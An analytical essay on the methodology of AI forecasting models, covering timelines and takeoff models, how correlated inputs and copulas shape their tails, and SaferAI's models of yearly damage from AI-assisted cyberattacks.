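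The AI 2027 model has the horizon grow with time, while the same group's next model, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, has it grow with effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the gain in effective compute between two AI models as the factor by which developers would have had to scale up computing power to get the same improvement with the old algorithms. If a new AI model uses twice the compute, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

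The forecasters define an Automated Coder as an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff, and they choose the time horizon it would need. They then use the fitted relationship between time horizon and effective compute to calculate how much effective compute it requires. The rest of the model simulates how fast effective compute grows, given chips, staff, and AI's own contribution to research. The Automated Coder arrives when simulated effective compute reaches the required amount.

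The curve can still reach infinity, but now at a finite amount of effective compute instead of a fixed date, so slower growth in chips or staff moves the date later. The curve's shape still matters. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one moves the forecast for the Automated Coder back five years, to 2034, though the exponential curve gives 2030 if doublings take four months.

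With Lifland's median inputs, the old model gave a superhuman coder arrival date of January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model gives December 2031, about three to five years later. The forecasters broke down the five-year shift as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of the inputs that govern the time horizon | about 1 year |
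| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | about 1 year |

The two-year item has two causes. The old model implicitly assumed that software never gets harder to improve, so doubling research effort would permanently double the pace of progress. It also overestimated how much AI would help before the milestone. The forecasters had estimated that help for the present and for the superhuman coder, and the model interpolated between the two. A bug in the interpolation caused half of the overestimate, and an optimistic choice of interpolation method caused the other half.

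Only the first row of the table includes new evidence about AI, and the forecasters say that improvements to the model changed their views more than the new data did. The new model gives a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date. A reader who took the old model's distribution as the full range of uncertainty would have badly underestimated how far a revision could move it.

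### Eight inputs instead of 33

METR found that changing one input to the AI Futures Model, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", could move the model's date by 21 years. This input sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, so it plays the role of $\alpha$. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's note, thinks time horizon is too loosely defined to determine this input. Kwa's simpler model, published in February 2026, does not use time horizon.

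It has two equations. The first describes software efficiency $S$, the factor by which better algorithms multiply each unit of computing power:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\lambda}C^{\zeta}\,S^{1-\beta}.$$

$L$ is the human workforce, $C$ is computing power and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI does half of them, each of the others gets twice as many people. The exponents $\lambda$ and $\zeta$ set the returns to labour and computing power, and $\beta$ sets how much harder further improvements become. The second equation gives the automated share:

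$$f=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v(\ln CS-\ln E)}},$$

where $CS$ is effective compute and $E$ is the amount at which AI can do half of the tasks. This is an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. The speed $v$ is uncertain. Going from 50% to 73% automation could take anything from a 4.5-fold to a 67-fold increase in effective compute.

Kwa gave each uncertain quantity a triangular distribution and sampled the quantities independently. The model's median date for AI being able to do 99% of AI research and development is in 2032, close to the AI Futures Model's date of December 2031 for a superhuman coder.

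The agreement shows that a forecast of fast progress by the early 2030s doesn't depend on a curve that runs to infinity. Kwa got that forecast without a superexponential horizon, the possibility of full automation, or any separate treatment of how well AI chooses research directions.

The closeness of the two dates is much weaker evidence that 2032 is the right year. Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and took the input ranges from other timelines models and from asking around. After 2030, computing power in Kwa's model approximately follows the AI Futures Model's projection. Both models also assume rapid algorithmic progress, which in Kwa's model is fivefold a year at the start of 2026. If chip production stalls in 2028, or if people have measured algorithmic progress badly, both dates will be wrong in the same direction. The two models forecast different milestones, so some of the closeness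 is luck. Kwa couldn't test the model on past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

The agreement also holds only near the middle. Most of the simpler model's runs reach 99% automation by the mid-2030s, while the AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs has a 90th percentile of 2062. Part of the difference comes from the simpler model's bounded triangular distributions, and part from drawing its inputs independently. Kwa notes that a date after 2036 requires both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. If we assume, for illustration, that the triangular distributions are symmetric, slow automation ($1/v$ above 3.6) has a 10% chance and steep diminishing returns ($\beta$ above 0.9) a 4% chance. Independent draws would produce both in 0.4% of runs. A common cause, such as AI research being harder than it looks, could raise that to as much as 4%.

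### Why the late tail is so long

Forecasts of the Automated Coder still stretch decades into the future. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates in August:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
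| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The 10th percentiles are five months apart, but the 90th percentiles are forty years apart. One reason for the long tail is that computing power can't keep growing at its current pace, because companies will run into limits on investment, chip production and energy. In Kwa's projection, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and the growth rate then declines from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. A tenfold increase takes 2.4 years at the 2.6-fold rate and more than ten years at the 1.25-fold rate. The projected workforce doubles every year until 2029 and grows by only 10% a year after that.

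The slowdown stretches out the late dates even when uncertainty about the requirement is symmetric. An Automated Coder might need ten times less effective compute than expected, or ten times more. If it needs less, it arrives a couple of years early, because the factor of ten it no longer needs would have come during the fast period. If it needs more, the delay is longer than that, because the extra factor of ten has to come during the slow period. Algorithmic progress shortens both waits, but it also slows if it depends on growth in staff and in computing power for experiments.

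The other reason is the chance that progress stalls or that the milestone never arrives. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence would not arrive by 2050. A forecaster who put the chance of it never arriving above 10% would have no 90th-percentile arrival date. Equations that always reach the milestone eventually can't produce a permanent stall, so forecasters add that chance by hand. Brendan Halstead, for example, lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by 2030 from 70% to 60%, and its probability by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

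This tail no longer includes deliberate slowdowns. Until August 2026, the forecasters had not decided whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and AI Futures Project admits that some of them had assumed the opposite of what the documentation implied. For the August dates, they assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who thinks a pause is likely should expect later dates, even if they accept everything else in the model.

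### The forecasts in 2026

The April update brought both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians forward by about a year and a half, Lifland's to mid-2030. AI Futures Project attributes most of this to METR's new measurements. Both forecasters had estimated the current doubling time at 5.5 months; Kokotajlo cut his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. At a constant four months per doubling, lowering the required horizon would bring his forecast forward by about six months.

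In August the forecasters added two ways of setting the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In its simplest form, this method assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time at five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. This date depends on the starting value. If the current uplift were only 1.2, the top of the range that METR had measured in an experiment, the date would be a year later.

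All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement justifies only a little, because the methods all estimate the effective compute required and then use the same simulation to convert it into a date, so they share any error in the simulation. AI Futures Project also acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views when they chose the inputs. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing some of the inputs.

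Another check compared the AI 2027 scenario with actual events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. At that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The most recent forecasts moved much further. In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Under the most aggressive of their distributions from less than three months earlier, there was less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

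On 10 November all of them forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder because the AI must match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments as well as write the code. Simple extrapolations of different trends put it between July 2027 and mid-2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the forecasters may have moved too far, and puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026).

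The forecasters also reran the AI Futures Model and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speedup. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs is February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May makes the date later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in a typical run that matches only the November figure. Filtering is a sound way to update a model on evidence, but here it relies on a part of the distribution that nobody had reason to examine closely. If 4% of 10,000 runs match, the new forecast comes from 400 runs with extreme inputs that the forecasters had considered unlikely. A different tail on one of those inputs could have moved the filtered median a lot while barely changing the original one. Lifland and colleagues list several possible explanations for the model's failure but reach no strong conclusion about which is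 right.

If the new forecasts prove correct, *AI 2027* was roughly right about the year. That would not show that the growth curve in its timelines model was right, because the evidence that changed the forecasts came from measurements of the pace of research inside one company. The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model, which agreed on the early 2030s, would both have been several years too late.

### Inputs estimated from the same data

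When a modeller estimates two inputs from the same observations, the errors in the two estimates are linked, even if the quantities are physically unrelated. The superexponential curve shows this. Suppose, in an invented case, that the time horizon has doubled six times in the last 36 months and needs ten more doublings. Every doubling may take 6 months, or each may take 10% less time than the one before. In the second case, if the past six add up to 36 months, the next must take 4.1 months.

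| Next doubling takes | Reduction per doubling | Implied length of the last six | Length of the next ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | none | 36 months | 60 months |
| 4.1 months | 10% | 36 months | 27 months |
| 6 months | 10% | 53 months | 39 months |
| 4.1 months | none | 24 months | 41 months |

The last two rows contradict the data, but a simulation that draws the doubling time and the reduction independently, each with even chances, would use them in half its runs. It would give a 25% chance of arrival within three years, whereas the two combinations that fit the data give 50%. The two impossible combinations also fall in the middle of the range, so including them makes the forecast look more certain than it should.

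Training compute and algorithmic progress are linked in the same way. Researchers can observe how fast AI improves, and they can estimate how fast training compute grows. They attribute whatever improvement is left over to algorithms. In logarithms,

$$\text{growth from algorithms}=\text{growth in effective compute}-\text{growth in training compute}.$$

Any overestimate of compute growth is therefore an equal underestimate of algorithmic progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. If outsiders overestimated compute by a larger factor for newer models, they have also overestimated its growth and underestimated algorithmic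 progress. Overestimating it by the same factor for old and new models would not affect the growth rates.

In Kwa's figures, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software improves fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If computing power actually grew twofold, software must have improved 6.5-fold to give the same total. If each of the two estimates is typically off by a factor of 1.5, drawing them independently gives a typical range for the total of about 7-fold to 23-fold a year, even if benchmarks show that it is close to 13-fold.

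How the 13 divides also affects the forecast once computing power slows. Suppose a milestone is a 1,000-fold increase away and computing power grows only 1.25-fold a year from now on. The wait is 3.8 years if software improves fivefold a year and 3.3 years if it improves 6.5-fold. (This leaves out the experiments that slower growth in computing power would prevent, which would lengthen both.)

The same ambiguity affects single data points. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored far above the trend in spring 2026, Todd listed several possible explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Anthropic might have increased training compute unusually quickly, which would bring future gains forward and could not continue at that rate. Or AI might have made its researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast, which would continue, though Todd doubts this explanation.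 A modeller who raises estimates of both compute growth and research speed in response to the jump counts it twice. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) illustrates the effect of treating the jump as a lasting trend. With a doubling time of one month and all other settings at their defaults, the AI Futures Model puts the Superhuman AI Researcher in January 2027.

Modellers can avoid the inconsistent combinations by sampling the growth of effective compute first, since benchmarks constrain it, then sampling the growth of training compute and subtracting it to get algorithmic progress. Filtering the runs, as Lifland and colleagues did in November, has a similar effect. It makes previously independent inputs correlated, because a run with slow algorithmic progress passes the filter only if other inputs compensate.

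## Takeoff models: a threshold, and a correlation with the arrival date

A timelines model estimates when AI will be able to automate coding or AI research. A takeoff model starts at that point and estimates how long AI takes to far exceed human ability. That length of time depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come faster or slower. It also matters whether takeoff tends to be fast when AI arrives early, because an early arrival and a fast takeoff together leave people the least time to prepare.

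### Returns to software research

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the point when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In the model, computing power then stays fixed and only software (algorithms, training data and similar methods) improves. Better software amounts to a larger AI workforce, which improves the software further.

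The returns to software research, $r$, are the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose software has just doubled, so the AI workforce is in effect twice as large. If $r$ is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work, and the larger workforce finishes it in the same time as the last one. If $r$ is 2, the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much work and less time. If $r$ is 0.5, it takes four times as much work and twice as long.

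In practice the effect is weaker in both directions, because twice as many researchers don't make progress twice as fast. Forethought captures this with a second input, $p$, and the time $T$ that each doubling takes follows the rule

$$T_{\text{next}}=T\times 2^{\,p\left(\frac1r-1\right)}.$$

With $p$ at its median of 0.3, each doubling takes 3% less time than the one before if $r$ is 1.2, 14% less if $r$ is 3.6, and 37% more if $r$ is 0.4. Software can't improve forever, so the model lowers $r$ by a fixed amount at every doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. An $r$ that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings to that limit, and from then on each doubling takes longer than the one before.

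| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | log-uniform |
| Returns to software research, $r$ | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | log-uniform |
| Distance to the limits, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 | uniform |
| Returns to parallel labour, $p$ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | log-uniform |

The simulation gives a 57% chance that at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and an 18% chance that at least ten do. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace. Forethought attributes half of that pace to growing computing power, so software alone must make six years of its usual progress to count as three. Forethought warns readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

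### Where the 60% comes from

Forethought also puts the chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump at about 60%. This figure needs no simulation. It is the chance that $r$ starts above 1, and for a log-uniform distribution that depends only on the two ends:

$$P(r>1)=\frac{\ln(3.6/1)}{\ln(3.6/0.4)}=\frac{\ln 3.6}{\ln 9}=58\%.$$

Other distributions over the same range give these results:

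| Distribution of $r$ | Median | Chance that $r$ exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform from 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | 58% |
| Uniform from 0.4 to 3.6 | 2.0 | 81% |
| Half the probability spread evenly from 0.4 to 1.2, half from 1.2 to 3.6 | 1.2 | 63% |
| Lognormal with 0.4 and 3.6 as its 10th and 90th percentiles | 1.2 | 58% |
| Lognormal with 0.4 and 3.6 as its 5th and 95th percentiles | 1.2 | 61% |

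The plain uniform distribution raises the chance of acceleration by 23 points, so it is not a neutral choice. Most of the increase comes from moving the median from 1.2 to 2. With the median held at 1.2, spreading the probability evenly on each side of it adds only about four points.

The tail hardly matters here either. All values of $r$ above 1 count equally, so moving probability from $r = 2$ to $r = 20$ would leave the 58% chance unchanged, though it would make the fastest takeoffs much faster. Widening the range to between a ninth of the median and nine times the median would lower the chance only to 54%. The chance depends on which side of 1 the median falls and how far it is from 1 relative to the spread.

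Forethought reached its median by starting with Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjusting it five times. Keeping the threefold range on either side, the chance of acceleration after each adjustment would have been:

| Adjustment | Median $r$ | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 | 65% |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | 97% |
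| Developers also improve AI after its main training | 4 | 100% |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 | 100% |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for | 1.7 | 74% |
| Improvements get harder before full automation arrives | 1.2 | 58% |

The fifth row is based on two estimates of how quickly image-recognition training became more efficient. Epoch estimates that efficiency doubled every 9 months, and OpenAI, holding the level of performance fixed, estimates every 16 months. Forethought multiplies $r$ by 9/16, which alone lowers the chance of acceleration from 100% to 74%. These adjustments are a better starting point for disputing the 60% than the shape of the distribution.

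### The initial jump matters more than the threshold

The 57% chance of three years' progress in one year is nearly unrelated to the 58% chance of acceleration. Even if the pace never changed after the initial jump, software would make six years of progress in one year whenever the jump was at least sixfold, which has a probability of $\ln(32/6)/\ln 16$, or 60%. The same calculation works for the other published results if progress stops when software reaches its limit.

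| Progress | Time | Forethought's simulation | Constant pace after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | within 1 year | 18% | 10% |
| At least 3 years | within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

In the top row, runs that speed up and runs that slow down roughly cancel out. The other rows depend much more on acceleration. A variant that Forethought ran fits this pattern. It also simulates the years before full automation, which justifies a higher median $r$ of 1.7 and a more distant limit. The chance of three years of progress in one year rises only to 59%, while the chance of ten years of progress in one year nearly doubles, to 32%.

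The initial speed-up is therefore the input worth debating for the three-year result. Four of Forethought's numerical estimates lie between 10 and 28, another is 5 and one is 417. Forethought deliberately chose a cautious median of 8, partly because weaker AI will already have made the easiest improvements. Raising the median to 15, the value in its simple economic model, while keeping the range at a quarter of the median to four times the median, would raise the constant-pace figure from 60% to 83%.

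Large gains don't require accelerating doublings. METR reports that in most runs of Kwa's simpler model, research output grows between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035, even though AI never quite automates all research.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model has a similar threshold, but this one depends on research taste, which is the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Its forecasters expect taste to matter most once AI does all the coding, because computing power for experiments will then be scarce.

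Suppose the value that AI gets from an experiment doubles $m$ times with each doubling of effective compute, while $\beta$ again sets how much harder further improvements become. With computing power fixed, the growth rate of software $S$ is proportional to $S^{m-\beta}$, so progress accelerates if $m$ is greater than $\beta$. Forethought's equations give a condition of the same form. Their growth rate is proportional to $S^{p-\beta}$, so progress accelerates if $p$ is greater than $\beta$, which is equivalent to $r = p/\beta$ being greater than 1.

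With Lifland's inputs, taste alone makes successive doublings of research speed come faster in 38% of runs. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Forethought's 60% covers every way in which better software adds research labour, including more copies and faster thinking, so the two figures can both be right. The medians lie on opposite sides of their thresholds, but both are close enough that a modest revision could move either one across.

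In 17% of the newer model's runs, the doublings shorten at least as quickly as in the AI 2027 takeoff model, where each took about 30% less time than the one before. But 38% of runs get from superhuman coding to superintelligence at least as fast as the older model's median. Computing power keeps growing in the newer model, so a fast takeoff doesn't need such a strong feedback loop.

In a 2026 reply published by AI Futures Project, Lifland calls the rate at which AI's research taste improves "by far the most important parameter for takeoff". Kokotajlo's median for it is 3.0 and Lifland's is 2.1. Putting Lifland's value into Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens the time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. The forecasters had no direct measurements of taste when they built the model, so they estimated the rate from how quickly AI had passed through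 the human range on other measures.

A direct measurement of taste would be of little use without a good estimate of how fast effective compute is growing, because the threshold depends on improvement per doubling of effective compute, not per month. Suppose, for illustration, that the value AI gets from an experiment doubles four times a year. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as in Kwa's figures, it doubles 3.7 times, and $m$ is about 1.1. If effective compute doubles twice as often, which is closer to METR's autumn estimate for Anthropic, $m$ is about 0.5. This factor of two is larger than the disagreement between Lifland and Kokotajlo.

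### Building a joint distribution with a copula

Two marginal distributions, one for the arrival date and one for the length of takeoff, don't determine how often AI arrives early and takes off fast. A copula supplies the missing pattern of dependence. The Gaussian copula, which borrows its pattern from the bell curve, works like this:

1. Draw two numbers from standard bell curves that have a correlation of $\rho$.
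2. Convert each number to its percentile on the bell curve.
3. Take the arrival date at the first percentile and the takeoff length at the second.

The dates and lengths keep their own distributions, however skewed, because step 3 only reads values from them. The textbook chapter *Copulas* notes that each table of correlations corresponds to exactly one Gaussian copula, and that setting all the correlations to zero makes the inputs independent. For the 33 inputs of the AI Futures Model, the table has 528 correlations. That is a lot to estimate, but far fewer than the 8.6 billion numbers in a full joint distribution with two possible values per input.

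Clemen and Reilly (1999) recommended this method to decision analysts, who had been looking for inputs they could treat as independent so they could ask experts for fewer numbers. An expert gives the marginal distribution of each input and the rank correlations between inputs, which measure how closely the ordering of one input's values matches the ordering of another's. Rank correlations suit skewed inputs because they don't change if the analyst switches from years to the logarithm of years.

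Under a Gaussian copula, the chance that AI arrives earlier than its median date and takeoff is also faster than its median is

$$\frac14+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

The formula comes from geometry. Points drawn from two independent bell curves form a circular cloud, so the chance of landing in a wedge from the center is the wedge's angle divided by a full turn. Without correlation, "early and fast" is a quarter of the circle. A positive correlation $\rho$ widens the wedge by an angle of $\arcsin\rho$, and a negative one narrows it. The chance is 17% at a correlation of −0.5, 25% at 0, 33% at 0.5 and 40% at 0.8.

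A Gaussian copula can match the middle of the distribution and still understate how often extremes coincide. Consider an invented alternative. One time in three, a common cause puts arrival and takeoff at the same percentile, and otherwise they are independent. The chance that both are below their medians is again 33%, but the extremes behave differently:

| If arrival is in its earliest | Independent | Gaussian, correlation 0.5 | Common cause one time in three |
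|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 40% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 33% |

Each entry is the chance that takeoff is equally extreme on the fast side. With a Gaussian copula, this chance falls towards zero as arrival becomes more extreme. An arrival at the 1st percentile is 2.3 standard deviations early, and a correlation of 0.5 shifts the expected takeoff by half that, about 1.2 standard deviations. Takeoff must be another 1.2 standard deviations faster to be equally extreme, and this gap widens for earlier arrivals. With a common cause, the chance does not have to fall towards zero, because the cause produces both extremes at once when it operates.

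Data can seldom show which pattern is right, because nobody has observations of joint extremes. Perrier (2025) proposes copulas for modelling AI risk and acknowledges that there are few data on AI's impact for fitting distributions. A modeller who cares about takeoffs that are both early and fast should therefore try at least one copula in which extremes tend to occur together.

### Does early mean fast?

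In the AI Futures Model, the steepness of the feedback loop is correlated with the arrival date of superhuman coding. Among the runs that reach superhuman coding in 2027, 35% have a feedback loop steeper than the AI 2027 model's, compared with 17% of all runs. By Bayes' rule, a run with such a steep loop is about twice as likely as the average run to reach superhuman coding in 2027. If, for illustration, 10% of all runs did so, the chance of both would be 3.5%, but multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent would give 1.7%.

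Part of the link comes from the equations, because some inputs strengthen the effect of automation both before and after AI masters coding, which makes the milestone earlier and the takeoff faster. The rest comes from the correlations the forecasters specified between progress in coding and progress in research taste. The forecasters don't say how much of the jump from 17% to 35% each part explains.

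Kokotajlo isn't sure the correlation's sign is right. If AI arrives late, companies will have accumulated vast computing power, and the first methods to succeed may use it very inefficiently, which leaves room for large improvements. Takeoff would then be extremely fast in late scenarios, so long timelines would often not mean a gradual takeoff. With a correlation of −0.5 instead of 0.5, the chance of a late arrival and a fast takeoff rises from 17% to 33%.

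Forethought's estimate of $r$ contains a link in the other direction. Its last adjustment lowers $r$ by 0.17 for every tenfold improvement in software before full automation, and Forethought expects a tenfold improvement to take about two years. If full automation arrived two years sooner, the median $r$ would be about 1.37, and the chance of acceleration would be 64%. The simulation has no arrival date, so it can't represent this link.

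### The Full Takeoff Model

In an older model, one input can make the link positive and another can make it negative. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. The model therefore covers an earlier period than Forethought's. Its main inputs are the computing power needed to train AI that can do all the tasks and the gap between that amount and the amount needed for the 20% level. Davidson's best guess for the gap was 10,000-fold, but anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold seemed plausible.

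The Full Takeoff Model then simulates how fast developers cross the gap through spending, better chips and better software, as AI does more of the research. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes two sets of simulations. The aggressive set changes only the distribution of the computing power that full automation requires.

| | Standard | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Median training requirement, in operations with 2020 algorithms | $10^{36}$ | $10^{31}$ |
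| Full automation possible, 10th percentile | 2029 | 2027 |
| Full automation possible, median | 2043 | 2033 |
| Full automation possible, 90th percentile | 2100 or later | 2054 |
| Takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

Changing a single input made the median arrival date almost ten years earlier and the median takeoff two-fifths shorter. Davidson gives two reasons why takeoff is shorter if full automation needs little computing power. First, the gap can't be large, because it cannot exceed the distance between today's AI and full automation. Second, developers would enter the gap while still using a small share of the world's chips for their largest training run, so they could cross much of it just by raising that share.

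With the training requirement fixed, the relation reverses. A larger gap means the 20% level needs less computing power, so useful AI comes sooner and speeds up research for longer. Full automation then arrives earlier, but takeoff takes longer. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on which input a forecaster is more uncertain about. In Davidson's overall results, early arrival goes with fast takeoff because the uncertainty about the training requirement spanned so many orders of magnitude.

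The technical documentation, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives slightly different standard medians of 2045 for the arrival date and 3.6 years for takeoff. The dates are now outdated because computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson assumed, and a later update of the inputs puts full automation around 2030. The takeoff percentiles leave out runs that don't reach full automation by 2100, about one in nine in the standard set. Those would mostly be slow takeoffs, so the published distribution looks somewhat faster than the model's full output.

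### How the two models sample linked inputs

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations and specified correlations between the inputs. The strongest correlation is between the growth rates of spending on different parts of AI, since a boom in one would probably reach the others. Medium correlations link a high training requirement to a large gap, and a low requirement to faster growth in spending, because spending would start from a smaller base.

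A filter adds further dependence. If a draw implies that AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development, the program keeps the training requirement and redraws the other inputs. It keeps the requirement because Davidson took that distribution from an earlier report that had already adjusted it for the lack of such AI. The filter mostly removes combinations of a low requirement and a large gap. It lowers the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold and the median takeoff from about five years to four. Allowing for the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work lowers the median takeoff further, to three years.

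Davidson wrote in a footnote to the Open Philanthropy report that the correlations were probably too strong, "extremizing the tail outcomes". The sampling ranges make the tails less extreme. Each input has a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half the draws are log-uniform between the first two and half are log-uniform between the last two, so no input except the training requirement can fall outside its range. Davidson didn't estimate which effect is larger, so the 1st and 99th percentiles of takeoff duration, 0.3 and 28 years, deserve much less trust than the median.

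Forethought describes no correlations between its inputs and samples $r$ and $p$ independently. It considers the objection that $p$ and $\beta$ might seem the more natural pair to sample, since $r = p/\beta$. If those two were independent, a high $p$ would tend to come with a high $r$, and the fastest takeoffs would be even faster. Forethought replies that the best evidence concerns $r$, the ratio between growth in research output and growth in research effort, so a higher $p$ should raise the estimate of $\beta$ and leave $r$ unchanged. This reasoning is sound, and it also favours sampling growth in effective compute before dividing it between chips and algorithms.

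The independence of the initial speed-up is harder to defend. In Forethought's economic model, the speed-up and $p$ both depend on the shares of research progress that come from labour and from experiments. When labour's share is 50%, the speed-up is 15-fold and $p$ is 0.3. At 40%, they would be about 9-fold and 0.24. A scarcity of computing power for experiments would therefore lower both. A high speed-up is also linked to a low $r$, because AI that speeds up research 30-fold probably follows weaker AI that sped it up tenfold and used up the easy improvements.

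These links may partly cancel, and they have little effect on the chance of three years' progress in one year, which depends mostly on the speed-up alone. But ten years' progress in one year usually requires a large initial jump, a high $r$ and a distant limit in the same run, so its 18% chance depends directly on how often the three occur together.

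## Cyber-misuse models that estimate yearly damage

SaferAI's cyber models also multiply a few uncertain inputs, but they forecast money instead of dates. For one type of attack, the expected damage in a year is

$$\text{actors}\times\text{attempts per actor}\times P(\text{success})\times\text{damage per success}.$$

In December 2025, SaferAI published nine such models, each for one combination of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapons designs. An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the third factor is a product of up to 14 probabilities.

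### From test scores to dollars

The modellers first use incident reports, crime statistics and past cases to estimate each input for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. An outside expert then reviews the estimates. To test this review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario. They warned the reviewer that some might be false, and the reviewer objected to all three.

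Estimating how much AI changes each input is harder, because no data connect an AI's test scores to crime. SaferAI therefore asks for judgements of how many attackers there would be, or how often they would succeed at a given step, if an AI could solve a particular hacking task and all easier ones but nothing harder. The tasks come from two benchmarks, Cybench (hacking-competition puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws). SaferAI reports results for AI as good as the best of October 2025 and for AI that solves every task.

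SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts for these judgements, and nine agreed. One model required about 50 estimates from each expert, with intervals and reasons, in two rounds separated by a discussion. The experts therefore covered only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the estimates while playing five different cybersecurity experts.

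### Which inputs rise together

SaferAI draws each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each quantity to those that depend on it directly. The benchmark score is a common parent (it has arrows to several inputs), so the number of attackers and their chance of success can rise together as AI becomes more capable. Attackers' skill could be another common parent, because each cyber scenario fixes the type of attacker but skill still varies within a type.

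Experts estimate the chance of each step assuming that the previous one succeeded. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* argues that this is enough, since an attack fails if any step does. But it is enough only if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones. In the earlier invented example, six steps each have a 90% chance of success in one kind of world and a 30% chance in another. Conditioning only on the previous step gives 60% for the first step and 75% for each of the rest, which multiply to a 14% chance that all six succeed. The correct figure is 27%. The error may be small in practice, because an expert who pictures an attacker that has already got this far will probably allow for all the earlier steps.

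When an attacker can try several routes, the method treats them as independent except for any steps they share. This overstates the chance that at least one route works if they all tend to succeed against the same poorly defended targets.

The models also omit any covariance between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although Murray and colleagues expect more people to attack when attacks are more likely to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attacker makes ten attempts a year, each success costs $1 million, and AI is equally likely to turn out to be a weak or a strong aid to attackers.

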